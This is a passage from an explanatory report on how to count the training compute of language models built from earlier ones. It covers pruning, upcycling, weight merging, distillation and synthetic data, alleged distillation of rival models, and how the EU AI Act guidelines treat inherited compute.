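r can't be calculated from this experiment, because Tang and colleagues trained only one model from random weights, at one length. After 400 billion tokens, the pruned model averaged 75.0, only 1.5 points more than after 120 billion. If the model trained from random weights improved faster than that over a longer run, the advantage of pruning would shrink, as it does in upcycling. Tang and colleagues describe pruning in two stages as consistently better, but it raised the average over the eight tests by at most 0.4 points.

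A pruned model will usually score below its ancestor unless the repair run is very long, so r should be below 1 whenever the ancestor was trained efficiently. But r can still be positive, and even a small value can matter a great deal because the ancestor used far more compute than the repair run. For the pruned Llama model, an r of 5 per cent would make the from-scratch equivalent six times the last-run compute.

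### When the share is near one, small or negative

The share r depends partly on how much the developer changes. If nothing changes, r is 1, but none of the experiments on changes of size establishes a share that high. The highest shares, around a half, come from the upcycled T5 models after a short extra run and the stacked model with 520 million original parameters. An outsider could reasonably use a large share when the successor is a grown model of the same type, the ancestor had trained for a modest number of tokens per parameter, and the last run was short.

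The share r is small when a developer upcycles a heavily trained dense model, and it becomes negative if the last run is long enough for an MoE trained from scratch to overtake the upcycled one. Upcycling can still make sense when r is negative if the developer got the ancestor free and needed a working model quickly.

Marco-Mini, the larger of the two models by Jiang and colleagues, illustrates the effect on a declaration. It has 0.86 billion active parameters, and its last run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Jiang and colleagues put the pretraining of leading models such as Qwen3 at up to 36 trillion tokens. If Marco-Mini's ancestor, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained on all of them, its training took another 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which makes the lineage sum six times the last-run compute. But the ancestor would then have had 60,000 training tokens per parameter, and Marco-Mini's last run was ten times as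 long as the period in which the OLMoE team's upcycled model kept its lead. The share of the ancestor's compute that counts towards the from-scratch equivalent is therefore probably close to zero or negative. Even if it were 10 per cent, the from-scratch equivalent would be 3.9 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of the lineage sum.

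## Merging: several ancestors and almost no new training

A developer who upcycles, grows or prunes a model starts from one ancestor and then trains the result further. Merging instead combines the weights of two or more trained models by simple arithmetic, often with no further training. Last-run compute is then close to zero. The parents usually share an ancestor, so it is easy to count that ancestor's compute more than once in the lineage sum.

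### Averaging weights and adding differences

The parents normally have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart at the same position in the others. The simplest merge takes a weighted average at each position:

W = c₁ × W₁ + c₂ × W₂ + … + cₙ × Wₙ

W₁ to Wₙ are the parents' weights, and the coefficients c₁ to cₙ add up to one.

If all the parents descend from one base model, the average has a second form, which *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on models for Thai and for finance, spells out:

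W = W_base + c₁ × (W₁ − W_base) + … + cₙ × (Wₙ − W_base)

Each difference in brackets, called a task vector, is the change that later training made to the base. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in a descendant trained on mathematics and 0.48 in one trained on code. The equal average is 0.52, which is the base's 0.50 plus half of 0.06 and minus half of 0.02. The sum includes the full base weight once, however many descendants are averaged.

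In this second form, the coefficients don't have to add up to one, and developers who use task arithmetic choose each one freely. Adding both changes in full gives 0.54. A negative coefficient subtracts a change, which can weaken a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes two refinements that reduce interference between parents. TIES sets the smallest changes to zero, chooses whether each weight should go up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE drops a random part of each task vector and scales up the rest.

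A developer can also merge only some layers, or only the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and take everything else from one parent. These recipes all need only a few operations per weight. Averaging two models of 671 billion parameters takes two multiplications and one addition per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹² FLOP. If 37 billion of those parameters are active for each token, as in DeepSeek-V3, the same compute would train the model on nine tokens.

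### Why a shared base matters

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their connections does not change what the network computes. Two models that start from different random weights therefore tend to hold similar features in different positions, and averaging their weights position by position mixes unrelated features.

Researchers measure the damage from averaging two models as a loss barrier. As *BUMP* (2026) describes, they compute the loss of many mixtures along the straight line between them, take the highest, and subtract the average loss of the two models. If the barrier is near zero, the models can be averaged in any proportion with little harm.

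Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, tested merging on five copies of BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words. Each copy had started from different random weights and seen its training data in a different order. They merged all ten pairs, testing 21 mixtures of each. Plain averaging failed. Reordering one model's neurons and attention heads to match the other's cut the perplexity (roughly, the number of candidates the model is choosing among) of an equal mix by a factor of almost seven. But a loss barrier of 3.71 remained, so the merged models were still far worse than their parents.

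Reordering has worked better elsewhere. *BUMP* credits *Git Re-Basin* (2022) with reaching a zero barrier this way, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that wide enough networks don't need reordering. Verma and Elbayad note that the earlier successes came mostly from simpler networks, such as image classifiers.

Starting from the same random weights isn't enough either. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) describes experiments on image classifiers in which researchers copied a network partway through training, then trained the copies separately on differently shuffled data. The copies had no barrier between them only if they had first shared some training, about 3 per cent of the run for a small network and 20 per cent for a larger one. Fine-tuned descendants of one language model have usually shared nearly all of their training, so they should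 easily meet this condition. Adding up the full training compute of each descendant would count that shared training more than once.

Models from different families are harder still to merge. In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call direct merging across Llama, Qwen and Mistral ill-posed because the layers differ in number and shape, and even parts with the same job encode information differently. They instead train a separate network to translate changes from specialist Qwen models into changes for a Llama model. This method averaged 71.4 on six information-extraction tests, against 78.4 for Llama models fine-tuned directly on each task. Because it needs training data, it is no longer merging in the strict sense.

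### TNG's Chimera models

The largest merges with published results come from TNG Technology Consulting, a company in Munich. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers combined two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and R1, which have 671 billion parameters each. V3-0324 answers briefly and directly, while R1 writes out long reasoning first. DeepSeek built both on the original V3.

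The researchers varied R1's share from 0 to 1, merging either all the weights or only those of the routed experts. None of the merged models was broken. General reasoning scores tended to rise smoothly with R1's share, but one behaviour appeared abruptly. Models with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced the marker that closes a reasoning passage, and those with less generally did not. These models all have the same ancestors, so all three compute counts based only on training history, including the mistaken one that adds up the parents' totals, give the same figure whether or not a model reasons.

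In April 2025 TNG released DeepSeek R1T Chimera, a merged model that has all of R1's routed experts and takes everything else from V3-0324. TNG did no fine-tuning or distillation. Each token uses only 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer and 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, so the routed experts must hold about 654 billion. About 98 per cent of the parameters therefore come from R1, but the merged model's outputs used about 40 per cent fewer tokens than R1's.

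Klagges and colleagues put the Chimera at about R1's level, judging by a mathematics contest and a chat benchmark. Harder tests were less kind. For its successor, R1T2, which TNG (2025) released in July with the newer R1-0528 as a third parent, the company published scores for both merges beside those of the parents:

| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T (first two) | R1T2 (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
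| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (code) | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 64.4 |

R1T falls between its parents on three of the four tests. R1T2 matches or beats V3-0324 and R1 on all four but scores below R1-0528 on each. TNG mostly took the parents' scores from published results and measured the merged models itself, so gaps of a point or two mean little. On these tests, at least, merging produced a model that was cheaper to run but not better than its best parent.

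### Searching for a good recipe

A merged model can also do something that none of its parents could. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI wanted a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. They started from three 7-billion-parameter models, all descended from Mistral-7B. Shisa Gamma is fluent in Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel are good at mathematics in English.

They chose the coefficients with an evolutionary algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm tries many recipes, keeps the better ones and varies them. It ran for 1,000 trials. In each, the merged model answered 1,069 problems translated into Japanese, and its accuracy was the recipe's score. They then tested the winner on 250 other problems, counting an answer as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

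| Model | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 2.0 |
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 |
| Abel | 30.0 |
| The same three merged with standard DARE and TIES settings | 35.2 |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 |
| Merged with the evolved recipe | 52.0 |

The requirement to reason in Japanese probably explains part of the jump, because a parent got no credit for problems it solved in English.

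Evolutionary search takes far less compute than training, although *Model Merging* (2026) notes that it takes a lot because it evaluates so many candidates. Akiba and colleagues give no compute figure, but their 1,000 trials come to about 1.07 million answers. If a question and its answer took 500 tokens together, at 2 operations per parameter per token, the search used roughly 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Shisa Gamma's ancestor was made by continuing Mistral's pretraining on 100 billion tokens of Japanese, which took 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, over 500 times as much. The search still belongs in last-run compute, since correct answers guided the final weights as they would in training.

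### A merge across sizes

In July 2026, Fan, Hou and colleagues, in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, tried averaging models of different shapes. They padded Qwen2.5-14B to the dimensions of Qwen2.5-32B, mostly with zeros and with layers that pass their input through unchanged, so that it still worked much as before. They then mixed the two models. Over 16 tests, the parents had mean scores of 0.704 and 0.742, and the best mixture had a mean score of 0.753.

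That mixture is almost entirely one model. Fan and colleagues tried only mixtures in which one parent or the other made up 2 or 4 per cent, because anything between about 10 and 90 per cent collapsed, as is expected of models without a shared base. To test whether such a small share of the second parent contributes knowledge or just a helpful disturbance, they took a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and added random noise of matching size in place of the other parent. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 0.657 at the start, 0.681 with noise and 0.703 with the merge, so noise alone produced about half the gain. On a test of logical inference, noise produced only about a sixth of the gain. Picking the best ratio by its benchmark scores may also have inflated the results slightly.

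### Fifteen or twenty-five?

Suppose a base model takes 10 units of compute to train. One developer trains it further for 2 units and another for 3. Somebody then averages the weights of the two resulting models, which takes almost no compute. If each developer has declared a lineage sum, the two sums are 12 and 13. Adding them gives 25, which counts the base model's training twice. Tracing the lineage and counting each run once gives 10 + 2 + 3 = 15.

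When n parents share one base, adding their compute totals overcounts by n − 1 times the compute of the base. R1T2 has three parents built on V3. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6PD formula. Counting that three times gives 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, even before adding post-training.

So the correct lineage sum is 15, because 25 units were never spent. Neither number gives the merged model's from-scratch-equivalent compute, which depends on its loss. With the exponent of 0.15 used earlier, a model worth 15 units should have a reducible loss about 6 per cent below the base's, and a model worth 25 should have one about 13 per cent below. The merged model's loss could match either value or neither.

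One reason to expect less than 15 is that the 2 and the 3 were spent side by side. A single model that trained for 2 units and then 3 more would have built the second stretch on the first. In an equal average, each descendant's changes count at half strength. Experiments by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, help to show what that costs. For each of several Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, they trained nine specialists in subjects such as algebra, biology and code. They merged these in different combinations, 10,866 merged models in all, and found that the average loss follows

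L = F(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists merged, F is a floor that depends on the base model's size N, A sets how much there is to gain from merging, and b is a small constant. At 32 billion parameters, the loss over all nine subjects fell from 0.493 for a single specialist to 0.430 when all nine were merged, and merging six gave about 90 per cent of that reduction. Each extra parent would add the base's entire training compute to the mistaken total again, even though the loss only approaches F.

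Wang and colleagues also found that merging came close to the performance of a single model fine-tuned on all the subjects at once. They describe the compute for merging as negligible, but if the developer trained the specialists in order to merge them, the total also includes the compute for that training.

The other reason is that the merge inherits its parents' credited share of the base's compute. If the descendant that added 3 units trained on code, the experiments on continued pretraining suggest that only a small part of the base's 10 units would count towards its loss on code. If that share is 10 per cent, the descendant has 3 + 1 = 4 units on code instead of 13, and halving its changes could leave the merge with fewer than 4.

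A merged model can also do far better on a narrow skill than any sum of its parents' compute would suggest, if each parent had part of that skill. On the Japanese math problems, the evolved merge scored 52.0, while Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 18.0. Llama 2's pretraining took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which Mistral-7B would have needed 20 trillion training tokens to match. The comparison is unfair to Llama, which had no special training in mathematics, but a regulator who ranked the two models by FLOP alone would have put them in the wrong order.

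### Averaging one run with itself

Developers also average checkpoints of a single pretraining run. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) merged pairs of public checkpoints of Baichuan2, a Chinese model. The checkpoint at 2.2 trillion tokens scored 54.98 per cent on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Averaging it with the checkpoint at 1.98 trillion tokens raised the score to 56.65 per cent. Merging checkpoints far apart in the run gave poor results.

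*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports consistent gains from the same technique at model sizes up to and beyond 100 billion parameters, provided the checkpoints come from the stable part of training. *Extra-Merge* (2026) compares averaging schemes on the small model GPT-2 and finds that an equal average gives the lowest loss, ahead of schemes that favour recent checkpoints.

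The right count for the two merged Baichuan2 checkpoints is 2.2 trillion tokens, because the later checkpoint already includes all the training of the earlier one. Counting them as separate parents would give 4.18 trillion. The from-scratch equivalent should come out slightly higher than the lineage sum, because averaging improves the model without further training. The excess disappears if the models used to fit the scaling law were averaged in the same way, and it seems fairest to treat this kind of averaging as part of the training recipe.

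### Merges of merges, and parents from several companies

Akiba and colleagues then merged their winning model with Shisa Gamma again, stacking selected layers of the two into a network of 10 billion parameters. The result solved 55.2 per cent of the 250 problems, 8 more than the earlier merge. Shisa Gamma now appears twice in the lineage, once as a direct parent and once through the earlier merge. Adding up totals at each step would count the 100-billion-token Japanese run twice and Mistral-7B four times, while the lineage sum counts each once. The documentation has to name the parents of the parents, because someone who knows only the last step cannot spot the repeats.

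Compute figures for each run can also be missing. Different organisations made the three models that Akiba and colleagues merged, and publishers of open models often release the weights without the data or a full account of the training. The Japanese model's publisher could report the length of its training run, but Mistral-7B's pretraining compute, by far the largest item in the lineage, has to come from Mistral or be guessed.

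TNG was in a better position to count compute, since all the parents of its merged model came from one developer that publishes token counts. But TNG had trained nothing itself, so if only the last training run counted, it would declare zero FLOP for a model that relies on at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of another developer's pretraining. The European Union has its own rule for combined weights. TNG's model card for R1T2 advises users in the EU to check the AI Act's requirements or stop using the model after 1 August 2025.

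If the parents share no base, adding their totals gives the correct lineage sum because no compute is counted twice. The sum can still be misleading. If Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B separately on the same number of tokens, the sum for Fan and colleagues' merge is about 44 per cent higher than for the larger model alone. But the average score rose by only 0.01, and one parent supplied at most 4 per cent of the mixture.

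## Distillation and synthetic data: inheritance without weights

Merging, upcycling and continued pretraining all produce a model that contains weights from an earlier run. A distilled model, the student, can instead start from random weights and learn from the outputs of another model, the teacher. By the 6PD formula, the student's own training takes the same compute with or without a teacher, so last-run compute doesn't show whether one was used.

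### Learning from probabilities and from text

Suppose a training text reads "the cat sat on the sofa". Ordinary pretraining raises the probability of "sofa" and treats every other word as equally wrong. A teacher might give "mat" 30 per cent, "sofa" 20 per cent and "chair" 15 per cent. A student that learns to match those figures finds out from one sentence which other words would have been plausible. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, combine the two signals at every position in the text:

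loss = (1 − α) × (−log p(next token)) + α × Σ q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

Here p is the student's probabilities, q is the teacher's, and the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. When α = 0 this is ordinary pretraining, and when α = 1 the student only imitates the teacher.

To get full probabilities, a developer normally has to run the teacher. Developers can also train a student on text the teacher has written, which requires access only to the teacher's answers. Lu and Liu note that recent commercial models mostly use this kind of synthetic data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In off-policy distillation, which is more common, the student trains on finished teacher outputs. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, which makes the method a form of reinforcement learning.

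Copying a model's weights transfers its abilities all at once, but only to a model with a compatible architecture. A student model of any size or design can learn from a teacher's outputs, but it picks up the teacher's abilities gradually, so the benefit depends on how much it trains on those outputs.

### Three costs

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, split the compute of a distilled model into three parts. With the usual shortcut of 2 operations per parameter to run a model on a token and 6 to train it, their formula becomes

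C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each was trained on. The terms cover training the student, running the teacher to produce its probabilities, and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues multiply each of the last two by a factor between 0 and 1, because a developer may already own the teacher or may use its stored outputs for many students.

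An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how a count of training compute can leave out the teacher. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a teacher with 3.4 billion parameters on 106 billion tokens, then used it to train much smaller students. They computed the teacher's outputs in advance and stored the 128 highest values for each token, so they treat the teacher's compute as negligible when comparing methods at equal compute. The table applies the formula to their larger student and to one of Lu and Liu's.

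| Student | Training the teacher (FLOP) | Running the teacher (FLOP) | Training the student (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guigon and colleagues: 0.735 billion parameters, 168 billion tokens | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 7.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Lu and Liu: 1.7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens, teacher with 8 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 8.0 × 10²⁰ | 5.1 × 10²⁰ |

If the teacher generates text instead, the middle term must also cover discarded text, as in reinforcement learning. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a case in which the teacher was an earlier stage of the same model. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones. This left about 627,000 reasoning examples in mathematics, code, science and logic, totaling about 4.1 billion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so generating those tokens took about 3.0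 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training on them once took three times as much. If DeepSeek discarded two answers for each one it kept, generating the data took as much compute as one pass of training. DeepSeek reports that creating the whole fine-tuning set, which also includes other kinds of examples, took about 5,000 GPU hours.

### What a teacher adds at equal student compute

Guigon and colleagues compared students trained with and without the teacher on equal compute budgets, using the best settings for each method. The larger student's loss on held-out web text was 2.639 without the teacher and 2.609 with it. The smaller student, with 123 million parameters, went from 3.063 to 3.005. The teacher's loss was 2.397, so distillation closed 12 per cent of the gap with the teacher for the larger student and 9 per cent for the smaller. Training students to imitate the activations in the teacher's middle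 layer brought no consistent improvement over imitating its outputs.

Lu and Liu's results can be converted into from-scratch-equivalent compute because they also trained the student's design without a teacher at several training lengths. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers, which had 0.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and had been trained on 10 billion to 300 billion tokens. The table shows how many tokens the student would have needed without a teacher to match the best result on each of three measures, estimated by interpolating between the runs without a teacher. Lower perplexity is better.

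| Measure | Without teacher | With best teacher | Tokens needed without a teacher | Credited share of the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the same kind of text | 12.2 | 11.7 | 71 billion | 6% |
| Perplexity on 11 other collections | 15.7 | 14.3 | 86 billion | 8% |
| Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks | 40.1% | 41.8% | 78 billion | 9% |

On these figures, last-run compute understates the student's effective compute by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. The conversion is rough for the last two rows, because Lu and Liu averaged the percentage gains on each test rather than the raw scores. They also tried 24 teachers and six values of α, so a developer who picked one teacher in advance would probably gain less.

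The best teacher in each of the first two rows had 8 billion parameters, and just running it over the student's text took 8.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than twice the compute that distillation saved. A developer who wanted only this one student could have reached the same perplexity with less compute by training it for longer instead.

Busbridge and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a larger set of experiments, with students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters. If the compute budget includes training the teacher and the developer wants only one student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss. If the teacher already exists or will serve other purposes, distillation gives a lower loss up to some amount of compute, which grows with the student's size, and ordinary training catches up beyond that point. The credited share of a teacher's compute therefore shrinks in long runs, as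 an ancestor's does in continued pretraining or upcycling.

In post-training the advantage can be much larger. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two ways of continuing from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, which had already gone through off-policy distillation and scored 55.0 on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours. If the two models were ranked by the compute of that last stage, the better one would rank far lower, because it used about a tenth as much. The 1,800 hours clearly don't include training the stronger teacher model.

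The two results differ partly because a student in pretraining can get most of the information a teacher provides from ordinary text, while a student in reinforcement learning has to find good solutions by trial and error. A teacher that already solves such problems removes much of that search. Qwen's researchers add that reinforcement learning left the share of contest problems their model solved at least once in 64 attempts at 90.0 per cent, while distillation raised it to 93.3 per cent.

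### Should the teacher's compute count?

The argument for counting the teacher's compute rests partly on these gains and partly on the risk of evasion. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer who trains a teacher above a legal compute threshold, never releases it, and sells a student whose own training falls below the threshold. They propose that regulators either apply the rules to any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold or lower the threshold for distilled models by the amount of compute distillation saves. They put the saving at up to tenfold. A tenfold saving would lower the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

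A tenfold saving is hard to defend as a general figure. The figure comes largely from students that are about ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as capable as its teacher. Its source plots only one set of training results, which suggests a saving of 60 per cent, or a factor of 2.5. Lu and Liu's results imply less than a factor of 2 for pretraining, though Qwen's comparison fits a factor of ten for one stage of post-training.

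Lawmakers have mostly decided against counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. The European Union excludes it, and New York deleted a distillation clause from its AI law. There are three main objections to counting it.

One objection to counting a teacher's compute toward its students is that a single teacher may have thousands of students, so adding up their declarations would count its compute thousands of times. The same is true of a base model with thousands of fine-tuned descendants. This is a reason not to add up declarations, since each figure describes what went into one model. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would correct the total, but it would have the odd result that a student's figure fell whenever the teacher gained another student.

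The objection is stronger for weak students. Guigon and colleagues' smaller student took 8.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and its teacher took 27 times as much, yet distillation closed only 9 per cent of the gap between them. If the law required a single total that included the teacher's compute, thousands of weak models would look strong. Reporting the teacher's compute on a separate line avoids this.

A second objection is that text written by AI models is all over the web, where developers can't reliably tell it from other text, so nobody could work out the compute behind it. DeepSeek, for example, writes that it pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add synthetic data. But it says some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

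A rule could still cover text that a developer generates, buys or collects from a known model, because the developer knows where that text came from. Model-written text scattered across the web is available to everyone who crawls it, so leaving that text out of the count does little to distort comparisons between developers. But a developer could evade the rule by publishing a teacher's answers on a website and then collecting them in a crawl. An outsider would need the developer's data records to catch this.

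The last objection is that nobody could say what proportion of the teacher's compute to count, and the evidence largely supports it. In Lu and Liu's experiment, the 8-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3 per cent after the teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8 per cent after it trained on 300 billion, which took ten times the compute. A teacher the same size as the student, trained on 300 billion tokens, also gave a 4.3 per cent improvement. Busbridge and colleagues saw the same reversal, which they call the capacity gap, in which a teacher becomes too good for a weak student to imitate. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar problem with written reasoning, where small students learn more from a weaker teacher's short explanations than from a leading model's long ones.

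Any fixed percentage would therefore be arbitrary. A declaration can instead name the teacher, state its compute and the number of tokens it supplied, and let readers decide how to weight them. Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law offers some help with the weighting, because it predicts a student's loss to within about 1 per cent from the student's size, the number of tokens it was trained on and the teacher's loss. But they fitted it to one collection of web text, and Lu and Liu found that a teacher's loss was a poor guide to how much the teacher helped on other kinds of text or on benchmarks.

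### When the teacher belongs to another company

A developer that distils its own model can look up the teacher's training compute. That isn't possible when the teacher is a rival's closed model, and in 2026 American companies and agencies alleged that developers were distilling rivals' closed models on a large scale.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It objects that these companies broke its terms of service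 and regional restrictions.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). It names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The argument for counting the teacher model's compute follows the same reasoning.

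China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the US, and accused Washington of a double standard. After the June accusation, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, made much the same point to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment. DeepSeek's statement about V3 covers only pretraining, so it neither confirms nor rebuts a claim about later stages.

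The public evidence doesn't establish how much the Chinese models gained from American ones. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. Anthropic has separately attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures the role of distillation across China's AI sector.

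If the accusations are true, the companies could report how many responses they collected and how many they trained on. They couldn't report the compute used to train Claude, because Anthropic publishes neither its parameter counts nor exact token counts. The distillation would also add little to the companies' own training compute. If the 28 million responses averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 56 billion tokens. A model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2, could train on all of them once with 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a per cent of the compute for K2's pretraining.

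## What laws and public databases count

A regulator needs a single compute figure for each model to decide whether it crosses a threshold. The experiments on ancestors don't provide one, because the credited share of an ancestor's compute can be large, tiny or negative. Lawmakers choose which training runs to add up rather than trying to measure that share. Their rules are least clear when a different company trained the ancestor.

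### How the European Union counts an ancestor

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops a broadly capable model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers have stricter duties if their model has "systemic risk", which the act presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The act counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward this total but has no rule for weights inherited from an earlier model.

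That rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with final authority, but the Commission will follow its guidelines when it enforces the act.

In an annex, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A provider that merges or averages existing weights, or uses them to initialise a new model, has to include the compute that trained those weights. This is the lineage sum along weight links, with every ancestor counted in full (r = 1). The Commission sets no minimum share of inherited weights for this rule to apply. Only 2.3 per cent of Solar Open 2's parameters came from Solar Open 1, but on a literal reading Upstage would have to include all of Solar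 Open 1's training compute.

A provider that trains on non-public synthetic data counts the compute used to generate it, including any samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. The provider doesn't count the compute used to train the model that generated the samples, even if that model was an earlier stage of the one being trained.

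Of the three uses of compute behind a distilled model, the EU total therefore leaves out the training of the teacher. For the larger student that Guigon and colleagues trained, the EU total would be 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP out of 4.0 × 10²¹. Their teacher scored existing text instead of writing new text. The annex doesn't cover scoring, but the general rule suggests that running the teacher this way counts.

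Providers may also leave out compute used to train reward models, run evaluations, and do research that helps the model only through what people learned from it. They may exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell such data from other public text. The Commission makes no exception for data that the provider published itself, so publishing a teacher model's answers and crawling them back would remove the compute used to generate them from the total.

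The European Commission allows estimates to be wrong by up to 30 per cent. A company could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and be within the margin even if it had really used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), was stricter and accepted approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent. Providers must still report the figure that triggers a notification to two significant figures, which is more precision than a 30 per cent margin can support. All operations count equally whatever their number format, including Cursor's four-bit calculations.

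The European Commission defines training compute more narrowly for models without systemic risk, counting only the operations "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". It generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's instruction to add the compute behind inherited weights refers only to the cumulative total, which is used for the 10²⁵ threshold. It is therefore unclear whether an earlier model's compute counts towards the 10²³ threshold.

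Alibaba's upcycled Marco-Mini falls in this gap. Its last training run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, and the total for its lineage is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That total assumes that its ancestor, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the same number as in one of the Commission's own examples, an unnamed language model with 600 million parameters.

### Later versions from the same provider

A different rule may decide Marco-Mini's case, because Alibaba made both models. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pretraining run, and treats everything the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. This applies before and after release, and to work another company does on the provider's behalf.

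DeepSeek-V3.1 is therefore a version of V3, and its extension adds 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. Providers have to keep tracking the total, since further training can push a model already on sale past 10²⁵ FLOP. They gain nothing by splitting a run. The rule also explains why each of OpenAI's training-data summaries covers later releases.

In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission says that providers constantly make small changes and often sell a heavily retrained model under a new name. It found no good boundary between a minor change and a new model, so for now it treats all versions that one provider derives from the same pretraining run as one model. It concedes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

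The European Commission's draft treated a provider's later training as creating a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the duties that come with systemic risk. Under those thresholds, V3.1 would have been a new model for documentation but not for risk assessment.

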